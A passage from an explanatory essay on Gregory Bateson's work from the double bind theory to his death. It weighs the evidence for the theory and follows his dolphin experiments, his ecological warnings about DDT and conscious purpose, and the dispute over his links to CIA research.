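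This is a convincing account of a painful visit but a much weaker explanation of his illness, because he was already ill when the visit took place. His mother may have stiffened because his illness had frightened her.

### The evidence

The team drew on therapists' reports, tape recordings of treatment, and interviews with patients and parents, sometimes together. Two mothers and one father also took part in intensive therapy. The team said that nobody had tested the hypothesis statistically. They had no comparison group of families without a schizophrenic member, so they could not show that double binds were more common in patients' families. They also chose the examples and supplied the hidden meanings themselves.

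Another of their cases depended heavily on interpretation. A young woman's mother had not told the daughter's doctors that she herself had had a psychotic episode during pregnancy and had spent six weeks strapped to a bed in a sanatorium. The authors treated her silence as a sign of deceptiveness. But a mother and daughter who have both been psychotic may also share an inherited vulnerability. Bateson did not deny that heredity mattered. In a 1955 talk, however, he compared the damaging family situation to the bacteria in a bacterial disease, which are not the only cause but are the one to identify.

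The closest thing to an experiment in the paper came from the hypnotist Milton Erickson. At a seminar, he seated a young chain smoker who had no cigarettes beside him and repeatedly offered him one. Each time, someone in on the plan asked Erickson a question, and he turned away before the man could take the cigarette. When another participant later asked the man whether he had got his cigarette, he replied, "What cigarette?", and then refused one. Bateson and his colleagues interpreted this as a double bind followed by amnesia, but one smoker's lapse of memory is weak evidence about how a severe illness begins.

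The Scottish psychiatrist R. D. Laing collected some of the missing comparison data. Inspired by the American work, he and Aaron Esterson studied the families of schizophrenic patients in London, and in April 1962 they began including "normal" families. According to Lienhard (2022), in *Ronald D. Laings „radical trip“*, Laing told his funders in 1965 that his measures separated the two groups "quite sharply". A year later he told a conference that Bateson attended that normal families mystified their children far more than he had assumed. Lienhard points out that each version suited its audience. The funders hoped for a difference that doctors could treat, while most people at the conference believed that society itself was sick. Laing never published the comparison, later saying that the normal families had been too dull to write about.

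Later research has not supported the causal claim. In *Family therapy for persons with schizophrenia*, Hahlweg and Baucom (2022) review the double bind and four similar theories, including Frieda Fromm-Reichmann's theory of the "schizophrenic mother". They report that none of the five gained empirical support, and that research to date has not shown that distorted family interaction causes schizophrenia. The theories also did not lead to effective prevention or treatment.

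Family theories of schizophrenia did do harm. Hahlweg and Baucom describe professionals who held parents, mainly mothers, responsible and who turned relatives away or ignored their requests for information. Readers who blamed mothers were not badly misreading the 1956 paper. Its definition allows fathers and siblings to impose a double bind, and Bateson said more than once that he cared about the form of the situation, not about which parent created it. But the paper's description of the family begins with a mother who cannot bear closeness, and the father appears mainly as someone too weak to intervene. Bateson and his co-authors showed little interest in what living with a psychotic child might do to a mother.

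### Family therapy and family treatment

The project was far more successful at changing how therapists worked. Jackson founded the Mental Research Institute in Palo Alto at the end of the 1950s, and Haley and Weakland worked there. It became a centre of family therapy, in which the therapist treats the exchanges among relatives instead of one person's mind. The field grew quickly in the 1960s and 1970s, even though the theories of schizophrenia behind it lacked support. A therapist can help a couple stop provoking each other without knowing what causes any mental illness.

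The family treatment that doctors now recommend for schizophrenia is based instead on research, begun in the 1960s, into "expressed emotion", meaning how critical or emotionally overinvolved a relative is when talking about the patient. A relative who makes more than six critical comments in a standard interview is rated high. A meta-analysis of 26 studies found that 48 per cent of patients who went home to families rated high relapsed within about nine months, against 21 per cent of those who went home to families rated low. These figures measure relapse in people who were already ill, so they do not show that families cause schizophrenia.

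In the 1980s therapists used this finding to design programmes for patients and relatives together, usually of about twenty sessions in the first year. They taught families about the illness and its medication, and helped them to communicate and solve problems without blaming anybody. Hahlweg and Baucom summarise five early trials with high-scoring families:

| Time after treatment began | Relapsed with standard care | Relapsed with family programme |
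|---|---|---|
| 1 year | about 50% | about 10% |
| 2 years | about 70% | about 20% |
| 8 years (one trial) | 88% | 67% |

The benefit was much smaller by the eighth year, but about fifty randomised trials now support family treatment, with moderate effects on relapse. British guidelines recommend it alongside medication, not as a replacement. In a Munich trial, all the families received the programme, and doctors either kept patients on a steady low dose or gradually withdrew medication until warning signs appeared. At eighteen months, 4 per cent of the steady-dose group had relapsed, against 35 per cent of the withdrawal group. The Palo Alto team was therefore right that the way relatives talk to a patient matters, but the evidence is for an effect on the course of the illness, not for a role in causing it.

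### Bateson's revisions and the quarrel over control

Bateson also revised the theory, but in a different direction. By 1960 he was describing the whole family as a system in which the patient's odd behaviour might fit everyone else's habits, and he wrote that patients' families behaved as the theory predicted. In a 1969 paper he criticised the original article for treating double binds as things that could be counted, which he compared to counting the bats in an inkblot. He now thought the theory described a tangle in the rules by which a person makes sense of messages, and he used a porpoise from his later work in Hawaii as an example.

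He also widened the theory to cover humour, art and poetry, and wrote that nothing in it could determine whether a person would become "a clown, a poet, a schizophrenic, or some combination of these". He accepted that genes must play a part and challenged geneticists to specify which part. This was honest, but it gave up most of what had made the theory important to psychiatry. Researchers cannot compare how often double binds occur in different families if they cannot count them. And if the same experience can produce a poet, some other factor must explain the illness.

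Bateson and his colleagues disagreed about what to do with the theory. "Toward a Theory of Schizophrenia" (1956) describes approvingly how Fromm-Reichmann treated a young woman who believed that a god had forbidden her to talk. Fromm-Reichmann told her to go back to the god and ask his permission, since in nine years he had not helped her. Whether the patient doubted the god or carried the message, she was taking part in therapy. The paper calls this a "therapeutic double bind" and expresses the hope that therapists will one day be able to produce such strokes of genius systematically. Haley pursued that hope. He came to see family life largely as a struggle over who controls the relationship, and thought that a therapist should take charge of it.

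Bateson moved the other way. In a 1959 lecture he told psychiatrists that false ideas about control were a sure source of "destruction and ugliness". He compared influencing people to reversing a truck with trailers. With one trailer, the driver must turn the wheels the opposite way from what seems natural, and he loses control if the angle gets too sharp. With two, he has almost no control, and people are like trailers with their own engines and destinations. Bateson advised studying the world out of curiosity and holding back from managing it. He later gave a scientific reason for leaving Palo Alto, saying that the next advances in studying levels of communication would have to come from work with animals.

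The later trials count partly against Bateson, since planned programmes did reduce relapse. But the therapists in those trials told families what they were doing and why, and trained them to manage without a therapist. His warning applies better to covert manoeuvres, whose effects on trust are harder to foresee.

### The dispute over LSD and the CIA

MKULTRA, the CIA's secret research on drugs and the mind in the 1950s and 1960s, also aimed at control. The historian Benjamin Breen connects Bateson with this world in *Tripping on Utopia* (2024), a book about Mead, Bateson and early psychedelic science. Members of Bateson's family and the scholars who look after his archive object to how it portrays him.

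Neither side disputes that Bateson was involved with psychedelics in the 1950s. He described his own LSD experiences in interviews. According to The Microdose's *Hey, whatever happened to the tapes you made when I was high?*, he also brought together the poet Allen Ginsberg and Joe Adams at the end of the decade, and Ginsberg took LSD with Adams.

Accounts differ on how much Bateson mattered to early psychedelic research. Fresh Air's *How Margaret Mead's research into utopias helped usher in the psychedelic era* (2024), which introduces an interview with Breen, puts Mead and Bateson at its centre. The family and archivists consider this sensationalised. Alexander Beiner mediated between the two sides and read transcripts from the 1940s that the archivists gave him. He reports that Breen thinks how central the couple were overall is open to interpretation.

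The more serious disagreement is about the CIA. According to Michigan Public (2024), Breen argues that Mead and Bateson worked during the war with a team that hoped to use hypnosis and mind-altering drugs against fascism, and that this research led to the CIA's later experiments with psychedelics in interrogation. Breen also cites a letter to Donovan after Hiroshima in which Bateson forecast unconventional warfare. Evans (2025), in *MK-Ultra didn't end. It was privatized*, adds that several scientists at the Macy Foundation's meetings, including Harold Abramson, did secret work for the CIA. The Washington Examiner also reports that Abramson took part in MKULTRA. A photograph of one meeting on altered states shows him in the same row as Mead. Evans, who admires Breen's book, says Breen thinks it very likely that both Mead and Bateson were involved in the CIA's research.

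Bateson's daughter Nora denies that he took part in MKULTRA. In *Communication is Sacred*, which she wrote instead of a point-by-point critique, she argues that his wartime propaganda work left him with a horror of manipulating communication. She quotes a biography in which his friend Geoffrey Gorer remembers him returning "very disturbed" by how the wartime agency had treated local people. She also repeats a family rumour, which she has never seen recorded, that he attempted suicide soon afterwards. Breen has published a detailed rebuttal of the archivists' criticisms.

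Gorer's memory is better evidence than the rumour, and the 1959 lecture shows that Bateson had come to distrust control by then. But he could have regretted one kind of secret work and still taken part in another, and in his official papers of 1944 and 1945 he had looked forward to more secret work. Breen's evidence, as these accounts describe it, shows that Bateson moved among people who worked for the CIA and that the agency may have built on research he knew. It does not show that he worked for the agency or knew what Abramson was doing. The surviving files may never settle the matter because, according to the National Security Archive, the CIA purged many of its records on the subject.

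## What did he work on and warn about from 1963 to 1980?

Bateson left psychiatry to study communication in animals, starting with octopuses. He and his third wife, Lois, kept about a dozen of them in their living room for over a year, but he could not find a grant to continue. John Lilly, a physician who hoped to talk with dolphins, then invited him to run the dolphin laboratory of his Communication Research Institute in the Virgin Islands. Bateson stayed about a year and decided he was not suited to managing a "dubiously funded" laboratory in such a difficult place. Taylor Pryor of the Oceanic Foundation offered him a post at the Oceanic Institute in Hawaii, where he wrote more than half of *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*.

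### Dolphins and relationships

Lilly wanted to teach dolphins English. Bateson doubted that they had anything a linguist would call a language and expected their signals to be mainly about their relationships with one another.

He based this on other mammals, including a pack of wolves filmed at the Brookfield Zoo near Chicago. Adult wolves wean a pup by pressing its neck down with open jaws. When the pack's leader caught another male mating, and therefore unable to get away, he pressed the rival's head down four times the same way and walked off. Bateson translated this as "I am your senior adult male, you puppy!" He thought a mewing cat similarly expresses dependence, using the sounds a kitten makes to its mother, and her owner has to work out that she wants milk. In his view, the great novelty of human language was that it could be specific about things other than relationships.

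Life in the sea has left dolphins without movable ears, with hardly any hair to bristle and often with a rigid neck, and they can read each other's faces only at close range. Bateson suspected that they used their voices to communicate what a dog shows with its tail and lips. People can partly understand a growl, because a louder growl usually means more anger, but he could not even guess what dolphin sounds meant. So he suggested that dolphins might use arbitrary signals, as human speech does, but for relationships instead of things. Such a code might be more like music than words.

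Bateson admitted he had not tested any of this. A Mr Wood, who had watched dolphins at Marine Studios in Florida for twelve years, told him at a conference on whales that he had seen remarkably little of the signalling Bateson was looking for. Bateson answered that even a withdrawn female, hanging still below the surface, holds the attention of the others, much as a withdrawn patient becomes the centre of a family. He may have been right, but if doing nothing also counts as a signal, it is hard to see what observation could have shown he was wrong.

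Bateson planned to catalogue the dolphins' movements, match them to situations and only then study their sounds. He later described his dolphin research as a partial failure. Biologists have since found that each bottlenose dolphin develops its own signature whistle, which others copy to address it. This supports his view that the sounds serve social life, though he had thought animals did not need to identify one another in their messages.

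### The porpoise experiment

Bateson had more success with an accidental discovery at Sea Life Park, the oceanarium next to the institute. Trainers there wanted to show the public how an animal learns. When Malia, a rough-toothed dolphin, did something conspicuous such as raising her head, the trainer blew a whistle and gave her a fish, and she soon did it again. The next show needed a new example, so the trainer no longer rewarded her for raising her head. Kuczaj and Eskelinen quote the rule Malia had to learn, as stated by Karen Pryor, one of the researchers: "only things which have not been previously reinforced are reinforceable."

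Malia began to invent movements of her own. Pryor and Chase recall in *Training for Variable and Innovative Behavior* (2014) that she swam fast, rolled onto her back and coasted across the tank with her tail in the air. Later she drew long lines in the silt with the tip of her fin. Bateson told the Office of Naval Research, which was studying dolphins for possible military uses, and a grant paid for a repeat with a young, inexperienced female called Hou. Pryor, R. Haag and J. O'Reilly published the results in 1969.

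In the first fourteen sessions, according to Bateson, Hou mostly repeated whatever had earned her fish in the previous session, and apparently did something different only by accident. Early on, she made the same leap and circle 25 times in twelve and a half minutes without a reward. Being wrong upset her so much that the trainer often broke the rules and gave her fish she had not earned. Before the fifteenth session she seemed very excited, and she then performed eight conspicuous behaviours, four of them new. Pryor and Chase date the breakthrough to the sixteenth day, when Hou did a mid-air flip 44 times and added three other movements nobody had seen her make before. Training ended after 33 sessions because her performances had become too complicated for the trainers to describe.

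Bateson also wrote that observers had never seen Hou's four new behaviours in her species. But Pryor and Chase say that Hou stayed within the species' normal range, and that Malia, not Hou, did things the trainers had not seen in any dolphin.

For Bateson the experiment illustrated the double bind. He argued that putting a mammal in the wrong about the rules of an important relationship causes it severe pain, but that an animal that comes through this may become more creative. Hou was distressed and did become inventive, but the experiment does not show that her distress led to her inventiveness, because there was no comparison animal that trainers had rewarded for variety without frustrating it. Animals also tend to vary their behaviour when a reward stops. Pryor and Chase describe gentler methods, such as rewarding every response to an unfamiliar object, and suspect that the distress of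 going unrewarded inhibits creativity.

Holth (2012), in *The Creative Porpoise Revisited*, re-examined the 1969 report and questioned even the simpler claim that a trainer can reward novelty itself. The training method has nevertheless spread. According to *Training the Concept of Innovate in Dolphins*, people have since asked killer whales, dogs and preschool children to "innovate" on cue.

### The argument against conscious purpose

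In Hawaii Bateson began to apply what he knew about feedback to pollution, population and war. He presented the argument in London in 1967 at the Dialectics of Liberation, a congress of radicals and psychiatrists. (*Steps* misdates the lecture to August 1968.) He developed it in a paper for a conference that he chaired at Burg Wartenstein in Austria in July 1968. His target was conscious purpose, by which he meant goal-directed thinking that sees only the short path to its goal and misses the loops to which that path belongs. The argument runs as follows:

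1. Bodies, societies and ecosystems consist of parts that would grow without limit if nothing checked them. Every species in an oak wood can more than replace itself, and competition and mutual dependence hold its numbers down.
2. Consciousness cannot take in the whole of such a system. A television set that displayed the workings of all its own parts would need extra circuits to do so, and then more circuits to report on those.
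3. Consciousness therefore works from a selection, which depends largely on what the person wants. Someone who wants D notices that B leads to C and C leads to D.
4. The person brings about B without seeing what else it affects, or how those effects will return.
5. Modern technology makes the disturbance far larger than it would once have been.
6. By the time the harm is obvious, other parts of the system have adjusted to the act and come to depend on it.

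Bateson's example of the last step was Prohibition, which created the bootlegger and then changed the police to deal with him. Both were likely to have reasons to oppose repeal. He thought institutions made matters worse. When "Mr. Smith" enters his company's boardroom, his colleagues expect him to think only of the company's purposes and to leave the wiser parts of his mind outside.

The third step is the most doubtful, and Bateson conceded that very little was known about how consciousness selects. People can also want a whole system to last, and when they do, they look for its loops. Farmers are as purposeful as anyone, yet Bateson himself credited every farmer with knowing that hunger alone cannot both limit a herd's size and keep it healthy.

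### DDT

In March 1970, Bateson testified for the University of Hawaii before a state senate committee in support of a bill, later passed, to create an environmental office in the state government and a research centre at the university. He described DDT as a stopgap to which the world had become addicted. Its power to kill insects was discovered in 1939, and people wanted it to protect crops and save soldiers from malaria. By 1950 scientists knew that it poisoned many other animals. But by then manufacturers had invested heavily in it, insects were becoming resistant, the animals that ate those insects were dying, and the human population had grown.

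He gave no equations, but the standard ones for predator and prey show how a sensible act can defeat itself. Suppose a spray kills pests and their predators at the same rate:

*dN/dt* = *N*(*r* − *aP* − *s*)

*dP/dt* = *P*(*bN* − *m* − *s*)

*N* is the number of pests and *P* the number of predators. The pests multiply at rate *r*, and the predators catch them at a rate set by *a* and breed by eating them at a rate set by *b*. The predators' natural death rate is *m*, and the spray kills both pests and predators at rate *s*. The two populations fluctuate around averages of *N* = (*m* + *s*)/*b* and *P* = (*r* − *s*)/*a*. With invented weekly values of *r* = 0.5, *a* = 0.01, *b* = 0.001 and *m* = 0.2, the averages without spraying are 200 pests and 50 predators. If *s* is 0.1, they become 300 pests and 40 predators.

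The pests do decline at first, so a farmer who counts them a few days after spraying thinks it has worked. They recover later because fewer predators are left to eat them. If the farmer responds by doubling the dose, the average rises to 400. Bateson's point was that this can happen even when the farmer is neither greedy nor stupid.

His forecasts were less sound. He told the senators it was "reasonably certain" that all fish-eating birds were doomed. The United States did not ban most uses of DDT until 1972, but brown pelicans and bald eagles still recovered. He also listed population growth among DDT's effects, which counts the survival of people saved from malaria as a harm. In another paper from the same year as his testimony, he called famine and epidemics "age-old correctives" for overpopulation and listed the refusal to put up with them among the sources of society's troubles, but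 he did not say who should have gone without protection.

### Can anyone correct purpose without purpose?

Banning DDT and setting up an environmental office were purposeful acts, and Bateson saw the difficulty in that. In October 1970 he chaired a conference with planners from the office of New York's mayor, John Lindsay. In a section he later added to his conference paper, he wrote that "we are not outside the ecology for which we plan".

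In the paper, Bateson advised the planners to protect flexibility, meaning unused room for change. An acrobat on a high wire, for example, falls if he can't move his arms freely. An overcrowded society uses up its flexibility when it builds roads and houses that make overcrowding easier to bear. Planners must therefore create spare room and stop people from filling it, and Bateson admitted that their advice on this point would have to be "tyrannical". That is an awkward conclusion for someone who had agreed with Mead in 1941 that planners should not treat people as tools. He tried to soften it by arguing that planners should explain their ecological reasons openly, even if other arguments would sell the plan more easily.

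His more general answer was that purpose does harm when it acts without the rest of the mind. An artist may set out to sell a picture, but has to rely on unconscious skill to paint it, so more of the mind takes part. Bateson thought dreams, poetry, love, contact with animals and "the best of religion" could also correct a narrow view. He was less sure about psychedelic drugs. He told the London audience that letting unconscious material pour out only exchanges one partial view for another, and that the harder task is to combine the two.

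Bateson based his case for humility more on how systems work than on virtue, arguing that a part cannot control the whole to which it belongs. His example was Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, who needed spies to tell him what Germans thought of his propaganda and so was responding to the public he was trying to direct. But the example does not show that Goebbels had little power, because influence that runs both ways can still be very unequal.

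Art and humility may persuade people to hesitate, but it takes deliberate scientific investigation to discover that a pesticide is killing earthworms. Bateson also failed to meet the standard he set for decision-makers. In January 1970 he said nobody should trust policies from people who had not made the new way of thinking a habit, and admitted he did not know how to think that way either, yet two months later he was advising the Hawaiian senate.

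### Difference and mind

The "new way of thinking" rested on a theory of information and mind, which Bateson explained in the same January lecture. The lecture honored the memory of Alfred Korzybski, who had coined the saying that the map is not the territory. Bateson asked what gets from the territory onto the map. His answer was differences, such as those in height or vegetation. If the land were perfectly uniform, a map could show only its edges.

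Bateson defined a unit of information as "a difference which makes a difference", because a piece of chalk differs from its surroundings in endless ways and an observer responds to only a few of them. A difference is an unusual kind of cause. The difference between a sheet of paper and a wooden lectern is not in the paper, the wood or the space between them. Something that never happened can also make a difference, as when an unsent tax form prompts the tax office to act. The officials act with their own energy, as a kicked dog does, whereas a kicked stone moves with energy from the kick.

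He then followed differences around a circuit. When a man fells a tree, each stroke of the axe depends on the cut left by the last one. The cut affects his eyes, which affect his brain and muscles, which affect the axe and the next cut. Bateson argued that the whole loop corrects itself, so the mind at work includes the axe and the tree. A blind man's stick is part of the system when we explain how he walks down a street, but not when we explain how he eats lunch. Bateson used the phrase "ecology of mind" for this view that ideas exist in circuits running through bodies and their surroundings.

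In 1969 Bateson listed four marks of a mind: it works with differences, it has closed loops, many of its parts use their own energy when they respond, and it corrects itself or runs out of control. A coral reef or a forest could therefore count as a mind. He spoke of people driving Lake Erie "insane" by polluting it, which made its insanity part of their own wider mind.

This is very useful advice about explanation, because anyone who considers only what happens inside the person's body will miss why the axe lands where it does. It doesn't follow that the tree takes part in thinking, unless "thinking" just means self-correction. Bateson accepted that, by that definition, a steam engine with a governor has a simple mind. The definition doesn't address whether the engine experiences anything.

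He also claimed that the unit of mind is the same as the unit of survival in evolution, which he took to be an organism together with its environment. His reason was that a creature that destroys its environment destroys itself. But he confused what survives in the end with what natural selection favours in the meantime. Individuals that take more than their share can leave more offspring for many generations, until the environment collapses.

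Bateson's remarks on computers follow from this theory and take up only a few pages of *Steps*. In a 1969 talk he said that a computer does not think, and that the person, the computer and the environment think together as they engage in trial and error. He allowed that a computer that controls its own temperature does some simple thinking, so he was objecting to drawing the boundary of the thinking system around the machine.

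In a 1966 lecture at Sacramento State College, Bateson warned that several governments were using game theory and computers to choose their foreign policy. Officials enter what they take to be the rules of international rivalry, and the computer works out the move least likely to lose. But a government that makes that move also confirms the rules, and rivals with their own computers do the same. The rules grow more rigid, when Bateson thought they needed to change. He thought better calculation could make the problem worse, because officials would feel less responsible for following the computer's advice.

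### *Steps* and its readers

*Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972) collected nearly everything Bateson had written except books and long analyses of data. It opens with "metalogues", invented conversations between a father and daughter about questions such as why things get in a muddle. Mark Engel, a student who helped choose the essays, recommended the book to his "brothers and sisters of the new culture". Stewart Brand, in his introduction to the 1976 conversation with Mead, reposted in *first and second order cybernetics* (2018), wrote that the book "wowed me out of my shoes" and predicted that Bateson would win a Nobel Prize for the double bind if he lived long enough. Brand's *CoEvolution Quarterly* brought Bateson readers far outside universities.

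In a 1987 preface, Bateson's daughter Mary Catherine recalled that people had often been bewildered or intoxicated by his work instead of agreeing or disagreeing with it. She warned new readers against thinking too soon that they had understood it.

The late essays deserve a critical reading because they make sweeping claims, often with little or no evidence. The DDT testimony names only one book, Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*. In the Sacramento lecture, Bateson traced much of the century's distrust to the broken promises of the Versailles treaty, and said that the publicist George Creel thought up President Wilson's Fourteen Points to trick Germany into surrendering. Wilson actually drew on a large team of scholars who had been studying possible peace terms. Bateson's general idea, that betrayal at a peacemaking does more lasting harm than trickery in battle, may still be right, but he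 offered this mistaken story as evidence for it.

### Santa Cruz, the Regents and Esalen

Bateson spent 1971–1972 travelling around the world with students on an international study programme, then joined Kresge College at the University of California, Santa Cruz. The Online Archive of California lists his title there as visiting senior lecturer, so at 68 he still had no permanent chair. His papers include an exam for a course on "Living Systems" and transcripts of his 1976 lectures on the ecology of mind.

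In 1976 Governor Jerry Brown appointed him to the Regents, the board that governs the University of California. This made him partly responsible for the kind of escalation he had been writing about since the 1940s. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out in *The Nuclear Weapons Laboratories and the University of California* (1978) that the university ran Los Alamos and Livermore, the only two laboratories that designed American nuclear weapons. Opposition to the arrangement was growing, but *Physics Today* reported that a study group, which included Michael May of Livermore, had advised the government to keep it.

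In 1979 Bateson resigned from the Regents' Special Research Projects committee in protest at the university's weapons work, according to Wikipedia (2018). He remained a Regent until he died. The university kept running both weapons laboratories into the next century, so his protest had no visible effect on policy.

In *Mind and Nature: A Necessary Unity* (1979), he tried to bring together for general readers the ideas scattered across his essays. He expanded his list of the marks of a mind from four to six, adding, among other things, that a mind's messages fall into logical types. He also argued that evolution and learning work alike, since in both, random changes occur and some are kept. Much of this was familiar, and when Mary Catherine reread *Steps*, she was surprised by how many of his important later ideas were already there.

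By then he had moved to the Esalen Institute, a retreat on the Californian coast, as scholar in residence. It was an odd place for him, since he complained that psychologists were preaching "an anti-intellectual gospel". His papers include the transcript of a session there with a psychic who claimed to channel a group called "The Nine".

At Esalen he worked on *Where Angels Fear to Tread*, a book about the sacred. He had already suggested that the larger mind of the planet's ecology might be what some people mean by God, as long as they did not imagine it standing outside the world or forgiving mistakes. He died on 4 July 1980 at the San Francisco Zen Center. Mary Catherine completed the book and published it under both their names as *Angels Fear* in 1987.
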